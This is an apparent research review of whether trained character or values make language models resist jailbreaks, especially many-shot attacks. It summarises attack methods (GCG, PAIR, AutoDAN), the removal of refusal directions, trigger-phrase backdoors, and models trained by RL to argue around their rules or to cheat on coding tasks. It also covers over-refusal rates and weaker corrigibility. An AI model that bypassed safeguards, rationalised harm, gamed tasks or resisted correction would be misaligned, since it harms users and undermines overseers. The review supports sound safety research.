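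### Consistency and many-shot prompts

Irpan and colleagues report no many-shot tests. Their closest case hides a harmful request in a long list of harmless ones, which is nearly the opposite of a many-shot prompt, where the examples are harmful. Han and colleagues' main tests used rewritten single requests. Neither set of results shows how attack success changes with the number of examples.

Consistency training would be easy to adapt to many-shot jailbreaking, with the final question as the clean prompt and the forged dialogue before it as the wrapper. A perfectly consistent model would give the same reply after 500 examples as after none, so its many-shot curve would be flat. The activation version would penalise the shift in the final question's internal representation that Chen and colleagues observed. But earlier training on many-shot prompts flattened the curve in Ackerman and Panickssery's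 experiments and not in Anthropic's, so the effect of consistency training would have to be tested.

Developers would also have to choose carefully what the model should ignore, because a model trained to disregard everything before the latest message could not learn a task from examples or connect a request with earlier signs of distress.

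## Training a character after pretraining

Consistency training teaches a model to keep giving the answers it already gives. Developers can also train the character behind those answers, so that helping with harm would be out of character. The closest comparison of this approach with refusal training comes from Latent Personality Alignment, a 2026 method that made a small model very hard to jailbreak without showing it any harmful requests. However, the method's own control experiments cast doubt on whether a better character explains the results.

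### Adversarial training on personality statements

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to keep giving the right answer while an algorithm interferes with its activations. Researchers normally use it on harmful requests, where the right answer is a refusal. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 66 statements about agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability from a public collection of personality-test items. In the main version, each statement describes the undesirable end of a trait, such as "I insult people", and the right answer is always "I do not agree with this statement". A fixed prompt presents the task as a self-assessment.

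Each training step has two parts. First, the algorithm searches for the change to the activations, δ, that pushes the model most strongly towards agreeing. It refines δ 16 times and keeps it within a fixed size ε. The researchers then update the model's weights four times so that it disagrees despite the change. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that minimise

average over statements x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x, δ) ]

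L is the loss on the disagreeing answer, and it is high when the model is unlikely to give that answer. The open model Qwen3-8B needed only 30 such steps, and a run takes minutes on one graphics processor. The standard version uses 75 times as many examples, with 4,947 harmful prompts, and adds 165,297 harmless prompts to preserve the model's abilities.

Merzouk and colleagues tested both versions on HarmBench, using direct requests and five attacks. GCG and AutoPrompt search for strings of text that make the model comply, PAIR and TAP reword the request, and AutoDAN works from templates. On Qwen3-8B, personality training brought success rates to zero or nearly zero in most of these tests, and it did at least as well overall as refusal training. The result was weaker on Llama 3 8B, where jailbreaks succeeded at similar rates against both versions and refusal training did better on direct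 requests.

The comparison was uneven in two ways. The researchers stopped refusal training when the model's general abilities began to decline, so the model was less robust than the one in the work that introduced the technique. But its refusal training also included requests from HarmBench, which gave it an advantage on the test.

After eight steps of personality training, direct requests to a third model, Mistral 7B, succeeded 33% of the time, down from 79%. Adding attack text made requests less likely to succeed, with rates of 3% for GCG and 1% for AutoDAN and AutoPrompt. These low rates partly reflect attacks that backfired, so they are a poor guide to how well the model would resist an attacker who adapts to it. The researchers did not design an attack against their own method.

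A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing everything. To check for this, Merzouk and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic. The original model refused 53% of them, the personality-trained model 66% and the refusal-trained model 99%. Personality training increased refusals far less than refusal training did, but it still cut the share of prompts the model answered by more than a quarter, from 47% to 34%.

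The 99% figure is also unusually bad for refusal training. Gemini 2.5 Flash still answered more than 70% of such prompts after Irpan and colleagues trained it to maintain its refusals under attack. The models and prompts differ, but refusal training evidently doesn't have to make a model refuse so many of these prompts.

### Good character, disguised refusal or neither

In the main version, the model practises only disagreeing, which may be little more than refusal training with different words. Merzouk and colleagues also retrained the model on several other sets of statements and answers, which helps to judge this possibility, though they did not set out to test it directly.

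| Version | What the model practised |
|---|---|
| Main | Disagreeing with bad traits |
| Positive only | Agreeing with good traits |
| Inverted | Agreeing with bad traits and disagreeing with good ones |
| Shuffled | Agreeing or disagreeing at random |
| Irrelevant traits | Answering about artistic interests, intellect and sociability |

Every version could bring the success rate of direct requests down to about 5%, but at that rate the main version scored at least 19% higher than any other on a short test of general knowledge.

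The positive-only version is evidence against the idea that the protection is disguised refusal, because that model practised only agreement. The inverted version learned to endorse statements such as "I insult people", yet it also stopped giving harmful answers, which counts at least as strongly against the idea that the protection comes from good character. The versions share the adversarial technique, which may provide much of the protection.

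The other versions lost a lot of ability, however, and a damaged model may fail to produce a usable harmful answer whatever its character. The labels clearly affect how much ability survives, and this is the best evidence that the content of the statements matters. Knowing how often each version refused harmless requests would be more informative. A control without any personality content, such as disagreeing with false sums, would also help.

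A sentence in the training prompt could also have taught the model to refuse. It allowed the model to decline any item that conflicted with its values, and supplied a stock refusal. When the researchers removed that sentence, direct requests still succeeded only 4% of the time, so it was not the main cause of the refusals.

Merzouk and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with bad traits suppresses a narrow direction in the activations and therefore interferes less with other abilities. They present this as an interpretation and propose comparing that direction with the refusal direction next. A stronger test would be to remove the refusal direction from the trained model, as Arditi and colleagues did with ordinary chat models. If harmful answers returned, the training had probably strengthened refusal; otherwise, it had added something else.

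### Writing a character into the weights

Latent Personality Alignment never checks whether the finished model has the intended personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained recognisable characters and tested how well these held, but did not measure whether the models complied with harmful requests. Their models include the sarcastic and poetic assistants that declined to help a user buy steroids.

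The training has three stages:

1. The researchers write a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. In distillation, a larger model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then teaches the model to prefer the first kind of answer.
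3. In introspection, the model writes about its own character and holds conversations with itself. The researchers fine-tune it on 12,000 of these texts.

They did this for 11 characters in each of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). The characters ranged from one devoted to human flourishing to one that sabotages users while pretending to help.

The researchers measured how recognisable each character was by training a classifier to tell which of the 11 had written a reply. They report its F1 score, which combines the share of a character's replies it finds with how often it is right when it names that character. A perfect score is 1.

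The first test added one of eight instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Models given a character through a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Full character training scored highest on average, and a judge model rated its replies more coherent than steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model being tested.

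The second test is closer to a many-shot prompt. The original model wrote the first reply of a conversation, the user asked for more, and the character-trained model wrote the second reply. With distillation alone, the F1 scores for the second reply were 0.79 in Llama, 0.66 in Qwen and 0.84 in Gemma. With introspection as well, they rose to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. The full training therefore made the models less likely to copy an earlier reply written by another model. But it also involved more fine-tuning than distillation alone, and there was no control with the same amount of fine-tuning, so the gain may not come from introspection in particular.

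This is evidence that training can make a character resist its context. But the saboteur only had to resist a single earlier reply from a normal, well-behaved assistant. In a many-shot attack, a good character has to resist hundreds of harmful examples. We would learn much more about anchoring by running the same test with more turns, and with harmful ones.

The characters also depended heavily on the setting. A separate test in 2026 ran ten of the released characters as agents, with a long system prompt and a set of tools, and applied the same classifiers to the emails they wrote. The macro-F1 score (the average over all characters) was 0.86 to 0.94 in ordinary chat but fell to between 0.29 and 0.55 in the emails. Guessing would score about 0.09. When the models only had to draft the email, without the agent set-up, the score recovered most of the drop.

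Some of this drop is probably harmless. A poetic assistant should perhaps write a plain business email. The classifiers were also trained on chat replies, so they may have missed traits that were expressed differently. But a developer who relies on character for safety needs it to carry over to agents, and the chat results alone do not show that it does.

### Rewarding good traits

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) ran a better-controlled test of values in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with difficult conversations in fields such as health, law and business. The training rewarded 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data.

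They then used a persona prompt at the start of the conversation to try to change how both models behaved. The table shows average scores on five health and mental-health tests, where higher is better.

| Persona prompt | Usual training | Trait training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Careless medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives disallowed mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

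With the careless persona, the usual model's score fell by 64% and the trait-trained model's by 26%. Both models improved by about the same amount with the careful persona, so trait training had not simply taught the model to ignore its prompt. Proponents of anchoring hope for this pattern, in which a model gives less weight to harmful context but can still learn from the rest.

Refusals explain only part of the difference. The trait-trained model refused more often on a broad set of alignment tests (23.9% against 13.2%) and slightly more often in everyday chat (2.7% against 1.5%). When the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. But they made this comparison only on the tests in their normal form, so refusals may explain more of the difference under the harmful personas.

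The content of the reward mattered too. A third model trained on the same conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness, showed no significant gain on ten representative tests. This suggests that what a model learns about good conduct can have an effect beyond that of the extra training. In Latent Personality Alignment, by contrast, even inverted labels could make harmful answers rare. The evidence on resistance to bad context is still narrow, since it comes from two harmful personas and tests of health advice.

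### When character is the weakness

If a trained character is hard to dislodge, a bad one should be too. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers to everyday questions about health, careers and cars. A model playing an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating assistant wrote the answers. The researchers then asked for help with harmful tasks, using prompts written to suit the trained character. These attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time before the fine-tuning and 45% to 81% of the time after it.

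A bad character can also stay hidden from an evaluator who tests only plain requests. In another version, half the training examples contained a trigger phrase and a badly behaved answer, and the other half had neither. The finished models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, but attacks that used the trigger and a matching prompt succeeded 44% to 95% of the time.

The results of Su and colleagues suggest that training in a *bad* character creates a weakness that refusals do not cover. This is narrower than their conclusion that forming a character is itself a risk for alignment. The original models also had a character, that of an ordinary assistant, and the same prompts almost never worked on them. The experiments also do not show how a good character would respond to a prompt tailored to it. For example, a very caring assistant could be more open than a plain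 one to harm presented as a kindness. Successful attacks were correlated with activity along the evil persona vector, but this does not establish that the activity made them succeed.

Ackles and Whitson (2026) object more generally, in *Blind Compliance*, that preference training gives models a disposition to seek approval because it rewards replies that raters like. An attacker can then give the model a persona that puts pleasing the user above everything else. They argue that written principles do not remove the problem, partly because newer methods build on older preference data and partly because an attacker can present refusal as a breach of those principles.

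This is a plausible explanation of why some persona-based attacks work, but Ackles and Whitson infer it from the design of the training and do not compare models trained with and without preferences. Dai and Patel's experiments provide partial evidence against it, since preference training stopped harmless examples from making OLMo more compliant with harmful requests. The objection to preference training also applies to refusal training, which commonly uses preferences too. If wanting approval is the weak point, one remedy is to train a character that cares about people without needing to please them, which a constitution can specify.

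The effect of a good trait on a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends on the attack. In tests by Park and colleagues on Llama 2 7B, a conscientious personality prompt made one attack far more successful, but it raised PAIR's success rate by only 4 percentage points and left AutoDAN's unchanged. Conscientiousness is also one of the three traits in Latent Personality Alignment, which was tested against five attacks, including PAIR and AutoDAN. A prompted trait is much shallower than a trained one, but these results are a reason to test character-trained models on more kinds of attack.

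### Harmful training after character training

A firmly anchored character should also survive later training that works against it. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their trait-trained model and a model from before reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. Both became worse at health questions, by 0.31 and 0.35 points on one benchmark. The gap was much larger on three broader tests of alignment, where the trait-trained model lost 0.10 points on average and the other model lost 0.36.

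The difference is large, but this time the comparison model had not received the same amount of training. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that any long run of reinforcement learning might make good behaviour harder to undo.

The same doubt applies to the released characters from *Open Character Training*. In another 2026 experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B without character training gave severely misaligned answers 7.0% of the time after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Every character-trained version did so less often, including the poetic and mathematical ones, and the humorous one had the lowest rate of the original characters, at 4.4%. It is hard to see how a sense of humour would protect a model's values, and extra training of any kind may make a model slower to change. The experiment could not rule this out because it had no model given neutral fine-tuning for comparison. The effect also depends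 on the model, since the sarcastic character made misalignment much worse on Llama 3.1 8B.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested character training against rewards that directly opposed it in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, the model that had resisted Dai and Patel's many-shot prompts, on a constitution with five rules. These included avoiding harm, being honest and preferring certain cheeses; the cheese rule was an easy way to check that the training had worked. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, while penalising it for answering the plain versions.

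The original model's rate of harmful answers to such problems rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Character training slowed this rise but did not stop it. The character-trained models reached 60% after 60 steps and roughly matched the original model after 120. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate after 120 steps was 65%.

A model trained on the constitution without the rule against harm resisted about as well, so the delay did not depend on that rule. Models whose constitution justified the rules by appeal to a value ended up about as harmful as models given the rules without a justification.

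Character training did change how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers and often treated the request as an ordinary puzzle. The character-trained models had evidently retained the rules but learned to argue around them. Showing them the constitution again did not restore their refusals. A developer could at least notice such arguments by reading the reasoning.

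Some of the character lasted in areas that the new rewards did not cover. For instance, the original model lied more after training on them, while the character-trained models' lying barely increased. A second kind of training rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The character-trained models learned to cheat on similar tasks, but they cheated about half as often as the original model on unrelated written tasks.

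Khursheed and colleagues tested one small model in a set-up they describe as deliberately artificial. Training is also a much harsher test than a prompt, because it changes the weights in which the character is stored. A character that gives way when training directly rewards harm might still withstand a long conversation.

### Drift from harmless training

Developers often fine-tune a finished model on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, and this too can change its character. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives, the formulas that define what a model learns from its examples. They used the same tasks for each and varied the amount of training up to 800,000 tokens. They measured persona drift by asking the models questions about psychopathic, narcissistic and Machiavellian traits, and vulnerability by using five fixed prompt attacks,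 including role-play and translation into Zulu.

Two of the objectives have appeared already, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The others work as follows:

- Conditional fine-tuning adds a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" to each example.
- Inoculation prompting explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some of the training prompts, so that the model associates such behaviour with being asked for it.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning with a comparison between good and bad answers.
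- KL-regularised fine-tuning penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B trained on school mathematics. The attack figures are averages over all amounts of training, with margins of error of 1.0 to 1.6 points.

| Objective | Persona drift after long training | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Clear | 8.5% |
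| DPO | Clear | 9.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | Clear | 10.1% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Some | 9.5% |
| ORPO | Almost none | 6.8% |
| KL-regularised | Almost none | 11.5% |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, better performance comes with greater vulnerability and more persona drift, while ORPO and KL regularisation largely prevent both. Their results on drift support this, but those on vulnerability are less clear. The objectives did differ after long training, when ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and inoculation prompting 9.3%. On average, though, KL regularisation had the highest rate in the table and supervised fine-tuning the second lowest. On the other three sets of tasks, the six averages were within 2 percentage points of each other.

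Models with a more stable persona were not reliably more resistant to attack. KL regularisation kept the model's answers about its traits steady but did not make attacks less successful on average. Inoculation prompting let those answers drift as much as supervised fine-tuning did, but limited the rise in attack success. The persona test consisted of questions about three unpleasant traits, so it may have missed changes that matter more for jailbreaks.

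Maiya and colleagues trained characters using DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning, the two objectives that Vennemeyer and colleagues associate with drift. But they added a KL penalty and a supervised term to the DPO stage, which makes that stage more like the two objectives that kept the persona stable.

### Untested against many examples

None of these studies varied the number of harmful demonstrations in a prompt, and no published experiment appears to have done so for matched character-trained and refusal-trained models. The persona prompts and fixed attacks each give a success rate at only one point, and the test with another model's reply used only one earlier reply. These results therefore cannot distinguish between a character that starts out safer, one that erodes more slowly and one that erodes only up to a limit.

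Latent Personality Alignment trains a model to withstand changes to its activations up to the size ε, so its protection against many-shot jailbreaking may depend on how far the examples shift those activations. Chen and colleagues found that adding more harmful examples shifts the activations at the final question further. If the shift keeps growing, enough examples could push it past ε, and the training would only increase the number of examples a jailbreak needs. The protection could hold for any number of examples if the shift levels off below ε. Researchers could check this on the trained Qwen model by measuring the shift and counting harmful answers as they add examples.

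## Training a character during pretraining

Latent Personality Alignment and the other methods of character training start from a pretrained model. Synthetic Persona Pretraining, which Minder and colleagues described in full in August 2026, instead trains the character during pretraining by adding the future assistant's moral comments to the documents. Models trained on these comments from the start made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but they were no harder to jailbreak than models trained on them only at the end of pretraining.

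### Comments in the training text

In the earlier paper *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems in the training data. Extra text about well-behaved AI improved the models' alignment scores, and the improvement persisted through post-training. But such text only describes assistants, and Minder and colleagues wanted the model to read its own assistant's words.

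The researchers wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and autonomy. Another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, read part of a document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, citing any relevant articles. They inserted the reflection at a random point in the document, after a special marker that would later open the assistant's turns in conversation. They prevented the model being trained from using the reflection to predict the rest of the document, so it still learned to predict the original text as usual.

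About 10% of the documents received a reflection. Half of the text selected for reflections came from documents that an automatic classifier had rated harmful, and the other half came from a random sample of benign documents, so that the persona would not speak only about harmful things. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

Post-training used 300,000 single exchanges between a user and the assistant, a tenth of them on safety. The same Qwen model wrote the assistant's replies, again with the constitution in its prompt. The purpose of this stage, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding, was to attach the persona from pretraining to the assistant.

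### Five variants and three measures

| Variant | Reflections in pretraining |
|---|---|
| Plain | None |
| Filtered | None, and no learning from documents rated harmful |
| From the start | Throughout |
| Late only | In the final stage |
| Both | Throughout, and again in the final stage |

The researchers trained all five variants at two scales, 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and gave them identical post-training. The from-the-start and late-only models learned from the same reflections, so the main difference between them was timing. At the larger scale, the late variants' final stage also ran for about 73,000 steps instead of 25,000, because each annotated document took up its own training window.

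The filtered variant is a poor test of filtering. When Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents that the classifier had put in its most severe category, it gave the same rating to 2.7% of them and labelled 61% benign.

Minder and colleagues measured three things:

- Constitution following. Each of 678 questions describes a situation and four possible actions, only one of which complies with the constitution. The model does not see the constitution.
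- Moral dilemmas. The model chooses between two actions, such as reporting fabricated results in a life-saving drug trial or hiding them. The score is the share of dilemmas in which it picks an action that involves a risk such as deception or power-seeking. Training never targeted these dilemmas.
- Jailbreaks. On most of eight benchmarks, an attack counts as successful if any of five replies is harmful.

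Only the jailbreak tests have the model write its own answers. The other two compare the probabilities it gives to the listed options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. These models are also unreliable at choosing a letter. On the constitution questions, they picked whichever option came first about 95% of the time, so the researchers presented each question in four orders and added up the scores. This removes the position bias, but a model that gives the honest option a higher probability may still behave dishonestly in a conversation.

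### Better values without better resistance

The table shows the advantage of the from-the-start model in percentage points.

| Measure | Scale | Over plain | Over late only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.7B | 2 | 4 |
| Moral dilemmas | 3B | 18 | 19 |
| Hard constitution questions | 1.7B | 6 | 7 |
| Hard constitution questions | 3B | 18 | 14 |

At the larger scale, models trained with reflections from the start made risky choices much less often, while adding reflections only late in training did not help. These models also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. The other models ranked learning and creativity highest, although the constitution mentions neither. On the full set of constitution questions, the model trained with reflections from the start scored 66.7% and the plain model 55.2%. Two larger, ready-made models scored above 92% on a sample of the questions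 without seeing the constitution, so the new character was still fairly weak.

The improvement did not extend to dilemmas about corrigibility, which test whether an AI would resist human attempts to modify it. The plain model did best on these. Anchoring a character firmly may therefore also make it less willing to accept correction, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one category in a small model.

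The models ranked differently on resistance to jailbreaks. All three variants with reflections resisted attacks better than the plain and filtered models. Of those three, the late-only model and the one with both did better than the from-the-start model. All the models refused harmless requests at similar rates, so the gains did not come from a general tendency to refuse.

The choice of post-training replies affected the success rate of jailbreaks more than the timing of the reflections did. When the researchers replaced the constitution-based replies with the source datasets' ordinary ones, the success rate against the larger model with both kinds of reflections rose from 12% to 39%. At the smaller scale, the five variants had rates between 13.9% and 19.4% with the constitution-based replies and between 35.1% and 43.7% with the ordinary ones.

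Another experiment suggests that refusals depend on the text used at the end of pretraining. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly pretrained model with a billion parameters and gave six copies different text for their final 500 million tokens, about 1% of their pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. The researchers then trained them to give more helpful answers, which made them refuse less often. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had finished pretraining on ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the one that had finished on safety text.

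The order of the training text made a clear difference. The researchers trained two more copies of the model on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders. On one benchmark, refusals fell by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 points when it came first. Prose about how AI systems should behave gave little protection in any of their measurements.

The safety text mostly preserved the habit of refusing. The copies' replies differed at most weakly in harmfulness when scored with a separate classifier, and the copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro did not study moral dilemmas, but their results fit the idea that late training strengthens refusals but has little effect on values. The effect also shrank to about half a point when the same 500 million tokens followed 4 trillion others, so a developer of a large model would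 probably need far more safety text.

### What persona binding does

Most of the improvement in values appeared only after post-training. The larger from-the-start model made risky choices 2.8 points less often than the plain model at the end of pretraining, and 18.2 points less often after post-training. The advantage also depended on post-training with the constitution-based replies. This is roughly what the persona selection model predicts.

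To test the connection more directly, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training reply that cited a particular article of the constitution. The from-the-start model still cited the missing article at 21% of the usual rate, on average. The plain model never cited it, because it had never seen the article. The result shows that the assistant can use something only the pretraining persona had learned, though it doesn't show that the assistant follows the article it cites.

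A simpler explanation is that the same Qwen model wrote the reflections and the post-training replies, so the from-the-start model had already practised the style used in post-training. Some of the smaller-scale results favour the persona account. Models trained on reflections rewritten in the third person did little better than the plain model on the constitution questions, although those reflections still discussed the same values. But scores at this scale ranged only from 26% for the plain model to 37% for the standard method, and guessing would score 25%.

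Minder and colleagues described the smaller models in an earlier forum post, and two of its findings changed in the full paper. The post reported that using a different assistant marker in post-training removed the method's protection against jailbreaks, but the paper found that matching the marker had only a small effect. The post also reported that reflections from the start protected better against jailbreaks than late ones. A reader pointed out that the difference was not statistically significant and came mainly from one benchmark, and the researchers largely agreed.

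The post also raised the problem that the new persona is only one of many in the network, and the others come from unfiltered web text. If an attacker can easily move the model to one of those with a many-shot prompt, how firmly training holds the model to the good persona may matter more than how good that persona is.

### Removing the refusals

Minder and colleagues tested the binding in two ways. In the first, they removed the refusal direction from each model's weights, using Arditi and colleagues' method. In the second, they left the weights unchanged but replaced the usual conversation format with plain text that began with five factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France.

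Both changes broke refusals in every model, and the models with reflections lost the most resistance. The researchers suggest that better alignment gives a model a clearer internal representation of harm, which makes that representation easier to find and remove. The models with reflections also had more resistance to lose.

The changes affected values much less. The two models trained with reflections from the start kept most of their lead on the dilemmas and the constitution questions, although removing the refusal direction lowered their scores. General abilities changed by at most three points, so the models still worked.

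Further training had a similar effect. The researchers trained the finished models on 60,000 examples from an unrelated educational dataset. The success rate of harmful requests without a jailbreak rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and reflections from the start gave no clear protection. Scores on values also fell in every model, but the models trained with reflections from the start still scored higher. Mixing in safety examples from the original post-training, equal to 5% of the new data, returned the success rate to about 2% and reversed most of the drop in value scores.

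None of these models went through reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily and can erode alignment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that earlier studies of training on text about AI had not tested whether the benefits survive the reasoning training used on frontier models.

### Two readings of the same results

Minder and colleagues conclude that a model's values are more deeply ingrained than its refusals. The improved choices carried over to dilemmas that training had not covered and survived changes that destroyed refusals. They also hardly depended on the amount of safety data in post-training, which the researchers varied from none to 60%. Jailbreak resistance, by contrast, improved sharply with the first few per cent of safety data and then levelled off. If they are right, early training gives a model a character that is hard to remove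 later, though it can be weakened.

The same results also support a less optimistic interpretation, that resistance to attack depends on refusals however good a model's values are. Arditi and colleagues had edited ordinary chat models, while Minder and colleagues had tried to give their models strong values. Even the models that scored best on values became vulnerable.

The two readings are compatible, because the tests measure different abilities. In the dilemmas, a model chooses between two described actions, while a jailbreak tests how it responds to a request for help. Kabir and Tiganj found that models trained to comply with harmful requests could still judge that those requests broke the rules. Early reflections may likewise have taught the model good moral judgement that has little influence on its replies.

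The multiple-choice format may also exaggerate how deep the values are. A model can answer a multiple-choice question about a dilemma without refusing, so there is little reason to expect its answer to change when researchers remove its refusals. Open-ended answers would be a fairer test. For example, researchers could remove the refusal direction and put the model in the drug-trial dilemma as an agent, with a real choice about what to report. Minder and colleagues expect more capable models to make such tests possible.

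The second reading matters more for the anchoring hypothesis. It suggests that a developer cannot count on good values to replace refusals, at least in models of this size. The first reading still gives a reason to train values early, since many harmful conversations contain no request that would trigger a refusal.

### One pretraining run per method

Minder and colleagues report each variant from a single training run at each scale, so their confidence intervals don't include variation between runs. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how large that variation can be. They started with 75 one-billion-parameter models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. From each, they made two models by applying the same safety training with the examples in different orders, for a total of 150. They collected 20 replies from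 each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how often the model failed to refuse each prompt.

They then compared the models in pairs, correcting the correlations for chance variation in the replies. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts worked best on both models.

| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 |
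| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

The attack template that worked best on one model, out of 91, also worked best on a second model in 67% of pairs when the second had new safety training, but in only 27% when it came from a new pretraining run. Most of the drop came from changing the run, and changing the data as well made little further difference. A jailbreak that works on one variant and fails on another may therefore reflect differences between the two runs more than differences between the training methods.

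How often a model breaks depends more on its data, which accounted for 49% of the variation between models, although the estimate is imprecise. Even so, when Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of six models per dataset. A single model's rate had a standard error of 3.44 points, so the difference between two such models has a standard error of √2 times that, or about 4.9 points. At the smaller scale, all five of Minder and colleagues' variants were within 5.5 points of each other on jailbreaks. This comparison is rough because the two studies scored attacks differently, but it is a good reason not to trust small differences between variants.

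The late-only model continued the plain model's run, and the model with both kinds of reflections continued the from-the-start run. Late reflections improved resistance to jailbreaks in both pairs, which makes this the best-supported of the jailbreak findings. Comparing the from-the-start model with the late-only one is less reliable because they come from separate runs. Both were trained on their data in the same order, but that may not make them much more comparable, because Chang and colleagues found that sharing only the data order did not make two runs detectably more alike.

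The 18-point improvement in dilemmas is much larger than the differences Chang and colleagues saw between runs, though they measured only jailbreaks. The improvement also appeared in both models with early reflections, but these shared most of one pretraining run, so they are not independent evidence. The effect was nearly absent at the smaller scale. Minder and colleagues believe that it grows with scale, which is plausible, but a lucky run could have produced part of the improvement. Repeating the larger run would take about 40 hours on 160 graphics processors, which is modest for a result this important.

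### Too little room for a many-shot attack

None of the eight jailbreak benchmarks uses a many-shot attack, and the models' 2,048-token context window leaves little room for one. Anthropic's malicious-use prompts used roughly 340 tokens per example, so only about six would fit, and that few had little effect on Claude 2.0. Post-training also included only single exchanges, so the experiments provide no evidence about drift over a conversation.

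The plain-text test comes closest. Five harmless questions and answers in an unfamiliar format were enough to break refusals, although it is unclear whether the examples or the format caused this. Ackerman and Panickssery found that forged dialogues with made-up markers needed training of their own, which suggests that the format matters. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing the plain format with no examples and the usual format with five.

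Researchers could also run a small many-shot experiment with yes/no questions about personality. At around 30 tokens each, more than 60 would fit in the context window. Minder and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could measure how quickly examples of bad character change the answers of the plain, late-only and from-the-start versions. If values trained from the start are better anchored, the from-the-start model's answers should worsen more slowly as examples are added, and not merely start out safer. Testing whether this also protects against harmful requests would require training the same variants with a much longer context window.
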